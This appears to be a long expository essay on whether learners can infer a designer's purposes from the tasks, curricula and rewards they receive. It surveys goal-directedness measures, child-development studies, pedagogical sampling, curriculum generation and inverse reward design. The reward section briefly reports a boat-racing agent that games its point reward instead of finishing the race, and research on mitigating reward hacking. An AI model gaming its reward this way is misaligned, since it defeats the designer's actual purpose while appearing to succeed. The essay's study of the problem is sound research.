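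The outcome depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. Suppose the device mixture contains every computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. One of these programs is an interpreter that can simulate any agent in the other mixture. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds only a fixed length to the description, roughly the length of the interpreter, however long the agent's behavior goes on. This means a sufficiently general model of how tasks arise contains models of purposeful designers. Orseau and colleagues suggest limiting this effect with a prior that also penalizes computing time. They present the result as a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

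Their experiments were small, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attempts the comparison in more complex environments. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the choice between two categories with a graded measure. They find the best-fitting β for the noisy chooser with a given goal, then measure how much better it predicts the behavior than random choice does. A mouse that can go left or right and goes toward cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The testing designer in the puzzle example scores only 0.06 per puzzle, because the preference for medium puzzles is weak.

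MacDermott and colleagues also found that success at an easy goal is weak evidence of purpose. They trained agents to reach the goal region of a small grid beside a cliff, then widened the region from one square to four. As the true goal became easier, optimal agents scored as less goal-directed toward it, because more of the possible policies would have done well. A set of varied, solvable puzzles would suit many purposes, so it gives little evidence of which one the designer had.

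### Whether the behavior would have been different

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticize the comparison of devices and agents because it considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, the method might count it as an agent because it is perfectly suited to stopping the water. They also object that when a system makes a single choice between two actions, the behavior is too short for a goal to compress it further.

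Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that goes right because it knows the cheese is usually there would go left if it learned that the cheese had moved.

The timing of a change matters in this test. Suppose experts replace a class of novices. If the designer hears about it before choosing the puzzles, the designer can choose different ones. If the medium puzzles are already in the envelope, the experts will get them anyway, and we can't infer from this whether the designer has a goal. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that an agent can take into account when it forms its policy from changes that come too late.

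Their method can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. In one version of their example, the mouse stands on ice and sometimes slips the wrong way. It adapts to the chance of slipping only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese, and it would stop adapting if position had no such effect. Similarly, we could ask whether the makers of a benchmark would still remove overlapping puzzles if overlaps had no effect on what the scores measured. If not, they removed overlaps only as a means.

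Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with the people who design it is an agent, because they would have built it differently for the rewired heater. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between a trained policy with fixed weights and the training process that produced it. A program that generates puzzles is, like the thermostat, not an agent by itself. A network that models only the program can predict everything it will produce, but the network needs to model people to predict how they would rewrite the program.

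This test requires experiments, or at least good guesses about their results. It also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model omits what the agent really wants, the method may label a means to it as the goal.

### The claim that everything can count as an agent

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behavior can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. They describe a system entirely by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. They imagine an environment that includes a success signal the system can't observe. This environment represents both the beliefs and the goal that an outsider attributes to the system, since it is the world the system supposedly believes it is in. A system is optimal if no other system would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

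They prove that a system is the only optimal one for some such environment exactly when its behavior is deterministic. For any deterministic system, there is a possible world in which any departure from its actual behavior makes success impossible forever, so only that system is optimal there. A system that acts randomly can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of other systems. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

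By this standard, a random number generator with a fixed seed has a purpose. We can interpret it as having the goal of producing exactly the tasks it produces, in that order, and the belief that any other task would defeat that goal. We can interpret the triangle that runs in circles in the same way. Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude such interpretations. McGregor and colleagues show that a system that is optimal for one environment remains optimal, after new observations, for an updated version of that environment. The update is Bayesian, except that it also assumes that success has not yet occurred.

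Two other works reach similar conclusions by different routes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices made beforehand, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what to accept as meaningfully pursuing a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system.

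The theorem rules out defining an agent as a system that is optimal for some goal. It is less damaging to the comparison in the grid, where the only goals were four balloons. A goal of the form "do exactly this" takes as long to describe as the behavior itself, so an observer who gives complicated goals a low prior gains nothing by assuming it. MacDermott and colleagues say that every measure of goal-directedness needs some protection against such goals. They define goals over outcomes, such as getting the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) concede that they can't yet determine with their framework which attributions are better or more natural. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits on a system's memory and other resources, and their theorem can fail under such limits.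 For instance, a decision maker without memory sometimes does best by acting randomly.

If they are right, it is a mistake to ask whether the process that chose the tasks is an agent in some absolute sense. We can still ask whether a short description of goals and beliefs predicts the tasks better than an equally short list of habits, and how a learner extends its predictions to new circumstances. A record of what a designer would do in every possible situation would predict the designer's choices as well as a perfect designer model, even if the designer's goal or budget changed. But a learner sees the designer act in only a few situations and has to extrapolate to the rest, and an assumption about goals affects how it extrapolates.

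### When a system has a designer model

Kepler's ellipses describe where planets go, while Newton's laws also explain why and apply to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The formulas they found were nonsense, such as a cosine of a cosine of one mass, and every sample of solar systems produced a different one.

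Their general method, the *inductive bias probe*, starts from a proposed model of the world that assigns each input an underlying state. The researchers repeatedly train the network on small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on this state. If the network has learned the proposed model, it should give the same answer to inputs with the same state and usually different answers to inputs with different states. Networks trained on the board game Othello did poorly on this test, although their preferred move was legal about 90% of the time or more. They tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, so they had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves but had lost some of the rest.

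A network might likewise keep only as much information about its designer as it needs to predict the tasks. Two designers might both set mostly medium puzzles for novices, one to test the novices and the other because medium puzzles are the cheapest to print. Until something changes, a network can predict the tasks equally well without telling the designers apart.

Transformers can also learn the deeper model of orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the first network's failure to its input, which encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols. The network never formed an accurate map of space. They gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. With a long context, it learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, but when it had only the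 most recent positions, it learned to compute forces. A network can thus predict well with either kind of model, and a modest design choice can determine which one it learns.

These results suggest a usable criterion. *A system has a designer model, for a stated range of goals, beliefs and options, if it uses limited evidence about these to predict what the designer would choose in situations that its training did not cover, and if a task-distribution model with the same data would not make the same predictions.*

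To build a test from the puzzle example, researchers could train a system on the choices of many designers and on records of which puzzles novices and experts can solve. In these data, designers who want to test their learners work only with novices. The researchers then show the system a few choices by a new designer and some evidence of what this designer wants, and tell it that the designer's pupil has become an expert. The system should now predict hard puzzles if the designer is testing the pupil, medium ones if the designer is saving on printing, and easy ones if the designer wants to encourage the pupil. Strict time limits and a choice of medium puzzles should lead to the same prediction if they are equally strong evidence that the designer is testing.

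A system could pass one such test by luck or by using a narrow rule about experts. The researchers should therefore also change the designer's budget, the available puzzles and the goal. As the changes add up, a separate rule for each soon takes longer to describe than one goal and a set of beliefs. A system may handle some changes well and others badly, so whether it models the designer will often be a matter of degree.

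Evidence from inside the network would help, because systems that behave alike can work very differently, as *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out. Finding that the designer's goal can be read off from the network's internal activity is not enough. Vafa and colleagues note that many different descriptions of the state may be readable this way and that the usual methods can't tell which one the network uses. Researchers would have to alter the apparent representation of the goal and check whether the predicted tasks change accordingly.

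A failed test is hard to interpret if the system's inputs can't convey that its designers have a new aim. The Tiny Recursive Model's only inputs are grids and a puzzle code, which can't convey this. Researchers could instead train it further on a few puzzles that serve the new aim, then see whether it improves on quite different puzzles that serve the same aim. They would need to compare this with its improvement on equally different puzzles that serve some other aim.

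## What the choice of tasks can reveal about a designer

Researchers can test whether a system models the designer, but training could only have produced such a model if the data supported it. The tasks a learner receives show how common each type is. To conclude that someone chose those tasks, the learner also needs some idea of which tasks it could have received instead.

### Comparing tasks with the pool

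Suppose a learner receives five tasks, all of type B, and knows that 20% of the tasks in the pool are type B. If a program draws tasks at random, the probability of five Bs is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If a designer picks B nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The five tasks are about 1,845 times as likely if this designer chose them as if the program drew them.

Now suppose the learner knows nothing about the pool and treats every share p of B between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of drawing five Bs at random is then the average of p⁵, which is 1/6, and the ratio falls to about 3.5. A pool that is mostly B explains the tasks almost as well as a designer who prefers B. The two explanations also make similar predictions, since the next task has an 86% chance of being B if it is drawn at random and a 90% chance if the designer chooses it.

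More tasks of the same type do not help. After n tasks, all of them B, the ratio is (n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ, which never exceeds 3.9. It even falls below 1 after 34 tasks, because a designer who picks B only nine times in ten should have picked something else by then. Information about the pool is worth far more:

| What the learner knows about the pool | Probability of five Bs from random drawing | Ratio in favor of the designer |
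|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| Ten random tasks from it, 2 of them B | 0.0048 | 123 |
| A hundred random tasks from it, 20 of them B | 0.00052 | 1,126 |
| Exactly 20% are B | 0.00032 | 1,845 |

A network that trains only on the published ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can't learn whether puzzles too hard for people are rare or whether the designers removed them. The benchmark's rejected tasks could provide this information.

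The ratio of 1,845 is also correct only if the learner knew in advance which type the designer would favor. If the pool has five equally common types and the designer was equally likely to favor any of them, the probability of five Bs given a designer drops to 0.12 and the ratio to 369. The learner then has to multiply this ratio by its prior odds. If it started with odds of 10,000 to 1 against a designer, the odds after seeing five Bs are still about 27 to 1 against.

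A learner who knows the pool of tasks can rule out random drawing but not a mechanical filter. Suppose a program discards most long tasks because it has too little memory, and type B tasks happen to be short. The program might deliver B nine times in ten, just as the designer would. The learner could correctly infer that something selected the tasks but wrongly infer that they were chosen for a purpose.

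### Children who watch someone choose

Young children seem to make the comparison with the pool. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, had three- and four-year-olds watch a puppet named Squirrel take five toys of one type, such as red discs, out of a box. For some children the box held only red discs. For others it held equal numbers of red discs and blue flowers, or 18% discs and 82% flowers. An experimenter then put out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder and asked which one Squirrel liked. Each child went through this twice, with different toys. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, give the results in the last column:

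| Share of discs in the box | Probability of five discs from random drawing | Average number of times children chose the disc, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 1.67 |

Guessing would give an average of 0.67. Squirrel took five discs in every condition, so the number taken can't explain the differences. The children must have used the contents of the box.

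According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, toddlers between 18 and 24 months old made a similar inference. They watched an adult pick five toys of a type that made up either 18% or 82% of a box. The adult played happily with the toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference for that type only when it was scarce.

Lucas and colleagues closely predicted the preschoolers' answers by modeling Squirrel as a noisy chooser. The model's predictions differed from the children's answers mainly when the box held only discs. Under the model, Squirrel's picks are uninformative in that case, but the children chose the disc somewhat more often than chance, though the difference was not statistically significant. The fit improved when Lucas and colleagues assumed that Squirrel could also have done something other than take a toy.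 They predict that the children's bias toward the disc would disappear if the children knew that Squirrel had to take one. Similarly, if a designer has only one type of task but could have set none, setting it is weak evidence that the task serves some purpose.

It is unclear how precisely children use proportions. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites later work with adults that supports the approach of Lucas and colleagues in more complex settings. But in *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, three- and four-year-olds did no better than chance at using the proportions of objects in boxes to pick the more favorable sample. The children who watched Squirrel may have noticed only that the discs were scarce.

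Children may also tend to attribute patterns to agents from the start. Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference* describes experiments in which infants too young to speak expected an intentional agent, not an inanimate object, to cause regular patterns. A network that starts from random weights has no such tendency, so training would have to provide it.

Programmers can also build this inference into a learner. Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022), in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, built an artificial learner that observes a tutor picking colored balls to reach a goal. Purple balls are the most common, and the learner has this information. If five demonstrations in a row are less probable than a set average, the learner treats them as deliberate and raises its estimate of the probability that purple balls achieve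 nothing. It learned best with a tutor who chose demonstrations to make the goal clear. But the researchers programmed in both the five-in-a-row rule and the conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would discover either through training.

A learner may also need to see tasks chosen by more than one designer. Lucas and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked a child for some food. Only 12.5% of what 14-month-olds offered was broccoli, compared with 69% for 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the simplest explanation after few observations is that everybody likes the same things, and that reliable differences between people become apparent only as observations accumulate. Similarly, a learner whose tasks all come from one designer can treat that designer's taste as a general fact about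 tasks. If several designers choose differently from the same pool, the learner has reason to attribute the difference to them, though it could still store a separate frequency table for each.

### Examples chosen to help

Many designers want the learner to learn something, and this affects which examples they choose. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, compare teaching with two kinds of random sampling. In *weak sampling*, someone picks any object at random and says whether it belongs to the concept. In *strong sampling*, someone picks at random from the concept's members. A teacher instead picks examples that will lead the learner to the right concept. The teacher's choice depends on what the learner will infer, and the learner's inference depends on how the teacher chooses:

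P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | example)^α

P_learner(concept | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | concept) × P(concept)

The number α measures how strongly the teacher favors examples that teach the concept well. If α is zero, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the concept, so random sampling is a special case of teaching. One way to solve the equations is to start with random sampling and apply them in turn until the probabilities stop changing. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

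Suppose a teacher is equally likely to have in mind the set {1,2} or the set {1,2,3}, and gives one member as an example. The example is 1, and α is 1.

1. If the teacher picks a member at random, 1 has a probability of 1/2 for the smaller set and 1/3 for the larger. The learner's belief in the smaller set is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60.
2. A teacher who expects this inference and wants to teach {1,2,3} will see that 3 would settle the matter, whereas 1 or 2 would leave the learner's belief in the larger set at 0.40. This teacher gives 1 with a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 1) = 0.22. For {1,2}, both members work equally well, so the probability of 1 is still 0.5. A learner who knows this has a belief in the smaller set of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.22) = 0.69.
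3. Another round of the same reasoning raises the belief to 0.72, and further rounds bring it toward 0.75.

If the starting point is weak sampling, the number 1 is equally likely for both sets. The learner's belief then begins at 0.50, rises to 0.67 after one round and 0.71 after two, and approaches the same limit.

The learner gains this extra confidence because a helpful teacher of the larger set would probably have given 3. The inference therefore depends on which examples the teacher could choose from. If 3 had not been available, seeing 1 would leave the learner's belief at 0.50.

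So far the learner has assumed that the teacher is helpful, but a learner who later finds out the right answer can check this. When the set is {1,2,3}, the teacher in step 2 gives 3 with probability 0.56, compared with 0.33 for a teacher who picks at random and 0.17 for one who wants to mislead the learner (α = −1). Each time the set turns out to be {1,2,3} and the example was 3, the odds that the teacher is helpful rather than random rise by a factor of about 1.7. Five such cases raise them by a factor of 13. When the set is {1,2}, the learner can't infer anything about the teacher's purpose from the example, because both possible examples are equally useful.

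A task-distribution model could explain the same five cases by recording that the example is usually the largest number in the set. We could separate the two explanations by changing the concepts that the learner might confuse. If the only alternative to {1,2,3} were {2,3}, a helpful teacher would usually give 1.

People do choose examples in this way. In one experiment, Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students rectangles on a screen and asked them to pick points that would help someone else infer where each rectangle was. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangles were in the corners. Of the points outside, 97% were close to the boundary. Other students had to infer a rectangle from two points inside it. Those who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but those who had picked the points themselves did not. Two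 points are far too few to identify a rectangle with certainty. That requires six particular points, which could take a very long time to turn up by chance.

Shafto and colleagues also tested what happens when people are wrong about where their examples came from. They showed 84 people three lines from a category of line lengths and asked which other lines belonged. Some people saw lines that earlier participants had chosen for teaching, often one short, one medium and one long, while others saw a random selection. The researchers told half of each group that a teacher had chosen the lines and the other half that the lines were random. People generalized most widely when they had a teacher's examples but thought they were random, probably because they mistook a deliberately wide spread for ordinary variation. They generalized most narrowly when they had random examples but thought a teacher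 had chosen them. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, describe learners as performing worse when they believe that helpful examples are random, although Shafto's experiment measured how widely people generalized, not how often they were right.

Ouyang and Frank studied how people teach more complicated rules by asking 39 people to explain four rules about strings of characters through examples. One rule was that the string must be exactly five digits. People often gave a string that fits, such as 12345, followed by one that nearly fits, such as 1234. As a result, each person's examples fell into about 3.3 clusters of similar strings, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Most clusters began with a string that fits the rule.

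These near misses are a clue about the designer even when the pool is unknown, since two random strings would rarely differ by a single character. But a program can produce them too. ACCEL, a method for generating training environments, makes small changes to earlier ones, such as moving an object. A learner could also learn that a string that fits usually comes before one that nearly fits, without modeling the designer.

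When Ouyang and Frank gave a learning program a model of a helpful teacher, it usually did better on the human examples than a version that assumed random strings. In one setting, its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.25 for the other version. The program only had to choose among three candidate rules each time. Because the researchers supplied the model of the teacher, the result shows that such a model can be useful, but not that training would produce one.

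A neural network can also learn to choose helpful examples. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a student network to infer rectangles from random points inside them. They then trained a teacher network to pick two points for this student, and it learned to pick roughly opposite corners. When they trained both networks together from the start, the student still learned the rectangles, but people could not recognize a pattern in the teacher's points. Opposite corners are therefore weak evidence of a human teacher, and the lack of a recognizable pattern is weak evidence that the examples were not chosen for a purpose.

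### Curricula that respond to the learner

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) analyzes a teacher who picks each example based on what the learner believes at that point. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the order of the examples doesn't affect the learner's final belief, but here it does, because the learner has to interpret each example in light of the earlier ones. Developers who shuffle tasks before training remove the clues that the order gives about the designer.

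Many programs now choose tasks automatically in response to the learner's results. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced a general framework for this. Developers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and the possible settings make up the task pool. An *environment policy* then assigns probabilities to these settings based on the learner's current behavior. The simplest policy ignores the learner and places walls at random. Another picks the mazes in which the learner scores lowest, but these often have no route to the goal.

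Their own method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the learner and picks mazes that maximize the difference between their scores:

regret = score of the second agent − score of the learner

The regret is zero if a maze is impossible, because both agents fail, and close to zero if it is easy, because both succeed. The program therefore favors mazes that the second agent can solve and the learner can't yet. As the learner masters simple mazes, the program has to build more complex ones to maintain a gap between the two agents' scores. Someone who saw only the sequence of mazes might think a teacher had chosen them.

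Later work also treats random choice as a special case. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the choice of a teacher that assigns every environment the same value. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses the same scheme to choose the learner's goal along with the environment. In principle, regret compares the learner with the best possible agent, but nobody can calculate this for complex tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that programs therefore have to approximate it.

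A rule for choosing tasks can be as simple as giving harder ones after success. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a language model on school mathematics problems sorted into five bands by how often the current model solved them. The model moved to harder bands according to its success rate. Its test accuracy reached 65.9% with the fourth band, compared with 64.5% when training stayed at medium difficulty. When training went on to the hardest band, accuracy fell to 64.1%.

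Suppose a learner notices that its problems become harder whenever it does well. It might infer a designer who wants it to improve and therefore looks for problems at the limit of its ability. But if the designer learns about the learner only from its results, the designer's choices follow

P(next task | results) = P(next task | g, b(results))

where b(results) stands for the designer's beliefs after seeing the results. As long as the goal *g* and the pool stay the same, the right-hand side depends only on the results. Some fixed rule will therefore give every task the same probability as the designer does. A longer record of the same kind can't separate the two explanations, and neither can a faster or slower learner, because the rule and the designer respond to its results in the same way.

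A program that follows a fixed rule and a designer who wants to teach a skill can choose different tasks when the designer learns something that the results do not show. Suppose the learner solves ten medium puzzles in a row, and the designer discovers that the answers were printed on the back. A program that follows "harder after success" will move on to hard puzzles, but the designer will probably set more medium puzzles without the answers. If the program moves on nine times in ten and the designer repeats the level nine times in ten, a repeat favors the designer over the program by 9 to 1. Three such cases favor the designer by 729 to 1.

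The learner also needs to know what the designer discovered, because otherwise the repeated level looks like one of the program's occasional exceptions. A narrow rule about printed answers could also produce the repeat, so the tasks would have to change sensibly after other discoveries, such as a fault in the grader or the learner's having seen the puzzles before.

A rule may also keep operating when it no longer serves its purpose. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied Prioritized Level Replay, a method that repeats environments according to how much the learner's results exceeded its predictions. They compared these priorities with *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability of solving the environment. Learnability is highest when the learner succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never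 does. In the most complex environments, the method kept giving high priority to tasks that the learner rarely solved, and which therefore had low learnability. A teacher who noticed this might have switched to easier tasks.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues did notice, but they kept the rule and changed how the learner trains, mainly by limiting the size of its weights. The learner then did better with the same rule and the same amount of experience. The tasks can change after such a repair, but the rule explains that change too, because it responds to the learner's new results. So a designer can act on a purpose without it showing in how the tasks depend on the results.

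The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests where the choice of tasks might reveal a designer's goal. A designer who wants high test accuracy would stop at the fourth band, even if the model's success rate in training qualified it for the fifth. A learner with access to the test scores could recognize why. Without them, a rule with only four bands could explain the learner's tasks equally well.

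## What rewards can and cannot reveal about a designer's purposes

Most tasks come with a reward, but the reward often does not fully specify the designer's purpose. In one boat-racing game, an AI system rewarded with game points went around in circles collecting them and never finished the race. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a system should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Because the designer wrote the reward with particular environments in mind, it is good evidence only about what the designer wants in those environments.

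### Working back from a reward to its author

Inverse reward design treats the designer as a noisy chooser, but the options are now rewards instead of tasks. The designer has a *true reward* in mind, which scores behavior by what the designer actually wants, and writes down a *stated reward*, which may differ from it. The method assumes that designers tend to state rewards that lead to good behavior on the training map:

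P(stated | true) = exp(β × V(stated, true)) / Z(true)

V is the amount of true reward that a robot would collect on the training map by pursuing the stated reward, and β is again the designer's reliability. Z(true) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward that the designer could have stated. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true)

Suppose the training map has a short route across grass and a longer one along a dirt path. The designer can state a reward that counts only steps, which sends the robot across the grass, or one that also penalizes grass, which sends it along the dirt. A designer who wants to protect the grass values the dirt route one unit more than the grass route, while a designer who cares only about speed values the grass route one unit more. If β is ln 9, each designer states the reward that better serves their purpose nine times in ten. A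 robot that starts with even odds on the two designers and receives the reward with the grass penalty should then put the odds at 9 to 1 that its designer wants to protect the grass.

Dividing by Z(true) keeps the robot from favoring designers who would be happy with anything. If every route were worth 100 units to some designer, exp(β × V) would be very large whichever reward the designer stated. The division gives each of the two rewards a probability of one half, since this designer would be equally likely to state either.

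Z(true) takes a lot of computation because it has a term for every reward the designer could have stated, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. Four terrain weights with ten possible values each would mean 10,000 planning problems.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first adds up the terms for a random sample of possible rewards, and the second sums over possible routes instead. With the second, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under the stated reward, then infers the true reward as if an expert had demonstrated that behavior β times. A larger β means the robot assumes the designer is more reliable.

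### Terrain that the designer forgot

Lavaland, the test environment for the method, is a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained 5% lava. The true reward penalized lava, which the designer had not thought of.

In the route example, a designer who fears lava and one who doesn't mind it are equally likely to state the grass penalty, because the map has no lava for the robot to enter. The stated reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. Even a stated weight of zero for lava is not evidence that lava is harmless.

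The robot must also account for this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, crossing some lava is equally likely to lose 10 units of reward, make no difference or gain 10, and that a shortcut across the lava saves time worth 2 units. On average the shortcut is worth 2 units, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is a loss of 8 units, so the robot goes around. The same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

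They compared this robot with one that took the stated reward literally, in four versions of Lavaland:

- The robot had a direct indicator for each terrain, including lava.
- Two sensors agreed during training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- Each cell gave 50 raw sensor readings, with no indicator for lava. The stated reward came from a regression on 1,000 examples of familiar terrain.
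- A classifier labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the stated reward depended on the label.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, and it reliably avoided lava when it had indicators. The results were similar with raw sensor readings. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target.

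No human designers took part. In the two versions with terrain indicators, the researchers drew the stated reward at random. The robot avoided lava even though this made the method's assumption of a competent designer false. The result therefore came more from the robot's information about the training map than from any information about its designer. A simple rule to stay off unfamiliar terrain might have worked as well.

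A designer model is more useful when something was present in training but never affected the outcome. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman setting up an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. When she tells the assistant to minimize the price, it picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She stops there, having forgotten about overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

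A rule against unfamiliar options would not help, because the $6 training flight was overnight too. With inverse reward design, the system would infer from her reward only which flight was best and remain uncertain about her view of overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the system ask her to choose between two rewards, one leading to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five small questions led to better decisions in new environments than using inverse reward design without questions.

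Attributing conflicting rewards to a designer can also reconcile them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people state a separate reward for each environment and treated all of them as evidence of one true reward. People needed 51.4% less time on average than when they had to find a single reward that worked in every environment. In new environments, the shortfall from the best possible behavior was also 69.8% smaller.

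A system that takes its reward literally has no reason to ask about overnight flights. It treats the reward as the definition of success, so an omission can't be a mistake. Researchers can still make such a system cautious. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. But the suspicion that the stated reward is incomplete then comes from the researchers rather than from the system's own inference.

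### What the method takes for granted

Inverse reward design doesn't explain how a system could discover its designer. The researchers supply:

- the assumption that a designer exists and stated the reward for a purpose
- the training environment that the designer had in mind
- the rewards that the designer could have stated
- the behavior that the designer expected from each of them
- the value of β
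- the possible true rewards and their prior probabilities

A network without these would have to learn them or do without them, and mistakes can be serious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as color values, probably none of the linear rewards in their set would be close to the true one.

The assumption that β is positive is easy to overlook. A designer with a negative β tends to state the worse reward. Reversing the signs of both β and the true reward leaves β × V unchanged, so a competent designer who wants to protect the grass is exactly as likely to state any given reward as one who wants the robot to trample it but keeps choosing the wrong means. The robot favors the competent designer only because the researchers ruled out the other by assuming a positive β.

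### The same tasks from two different designers

Even ordinary mistakes can cause this problem. Suppose one designer wants to test learners and judges the difficulty of puzzles correctly. Another wants to encourage learners with puzzles they can solve comfortably, but thinks every puzzle is one level easier than it is.

| Learners | Puzzles that would test them | Puzzles that would encourage them | What both designers set |
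|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Medium | Easy | Medium |
| Experts | Hard | Medium | Hard |

If both designers depart from this pattern equally often and in the same ways, every series of puzzles is equally likely from either of them. Replacing the novices with experts does not help us tell them apart. Showing the second designer how many novices fail would help only if that designer learned from this and switched to easy puzzles. A designer who never corrected the error would keep choosing exactly like the first.

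Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases. For any reward and any behavior, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The proof is trivial, since one such planner produces the behavior whatever the reward. More observation does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

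The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that this does not help either:

1. Every reward and planner that fit the behavior can generate it, so they can't be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the behavior into a trivial explanation. For example, the person may want nothing and simply act this way, or may want only to act in exactly this way.
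3. These trivial explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A realistic account of the person would also have to specify many biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details and classify them as errors, though behavior alone does not show that they are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is probably more complex than the trivial ones.

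### Whether simplicity could still work

The conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. A realistic account of a person is complex, but so is the person's behavior, and the proof does not rule out the possibility that the shortest program for that behavior itself works by pursuing goals with limited planning. In that case, the trivial explanations would be slightly longer than the realistic one, because they have to contain this program and add something to it.

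A system meant to help a designer has to separate the goal from the planner, because it should pursue the goal without repeating the designer's mistakes. Physicists don't need a similar separation to predict events, because they use their laws and initial conditions together. So the argument doesn't imply that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw, even though a single law that lists every event could explain the history of the universe.

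The explanation with both signs reversed is harder to dismiss. A program that minimizes a cost is about as short as one that maximizes a reward, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either explanation. Physicists could similarly swap the labels of positive and negative charge throughout their theory without changing any prediction. But a system that adopted the reversed goal would work against the designer.

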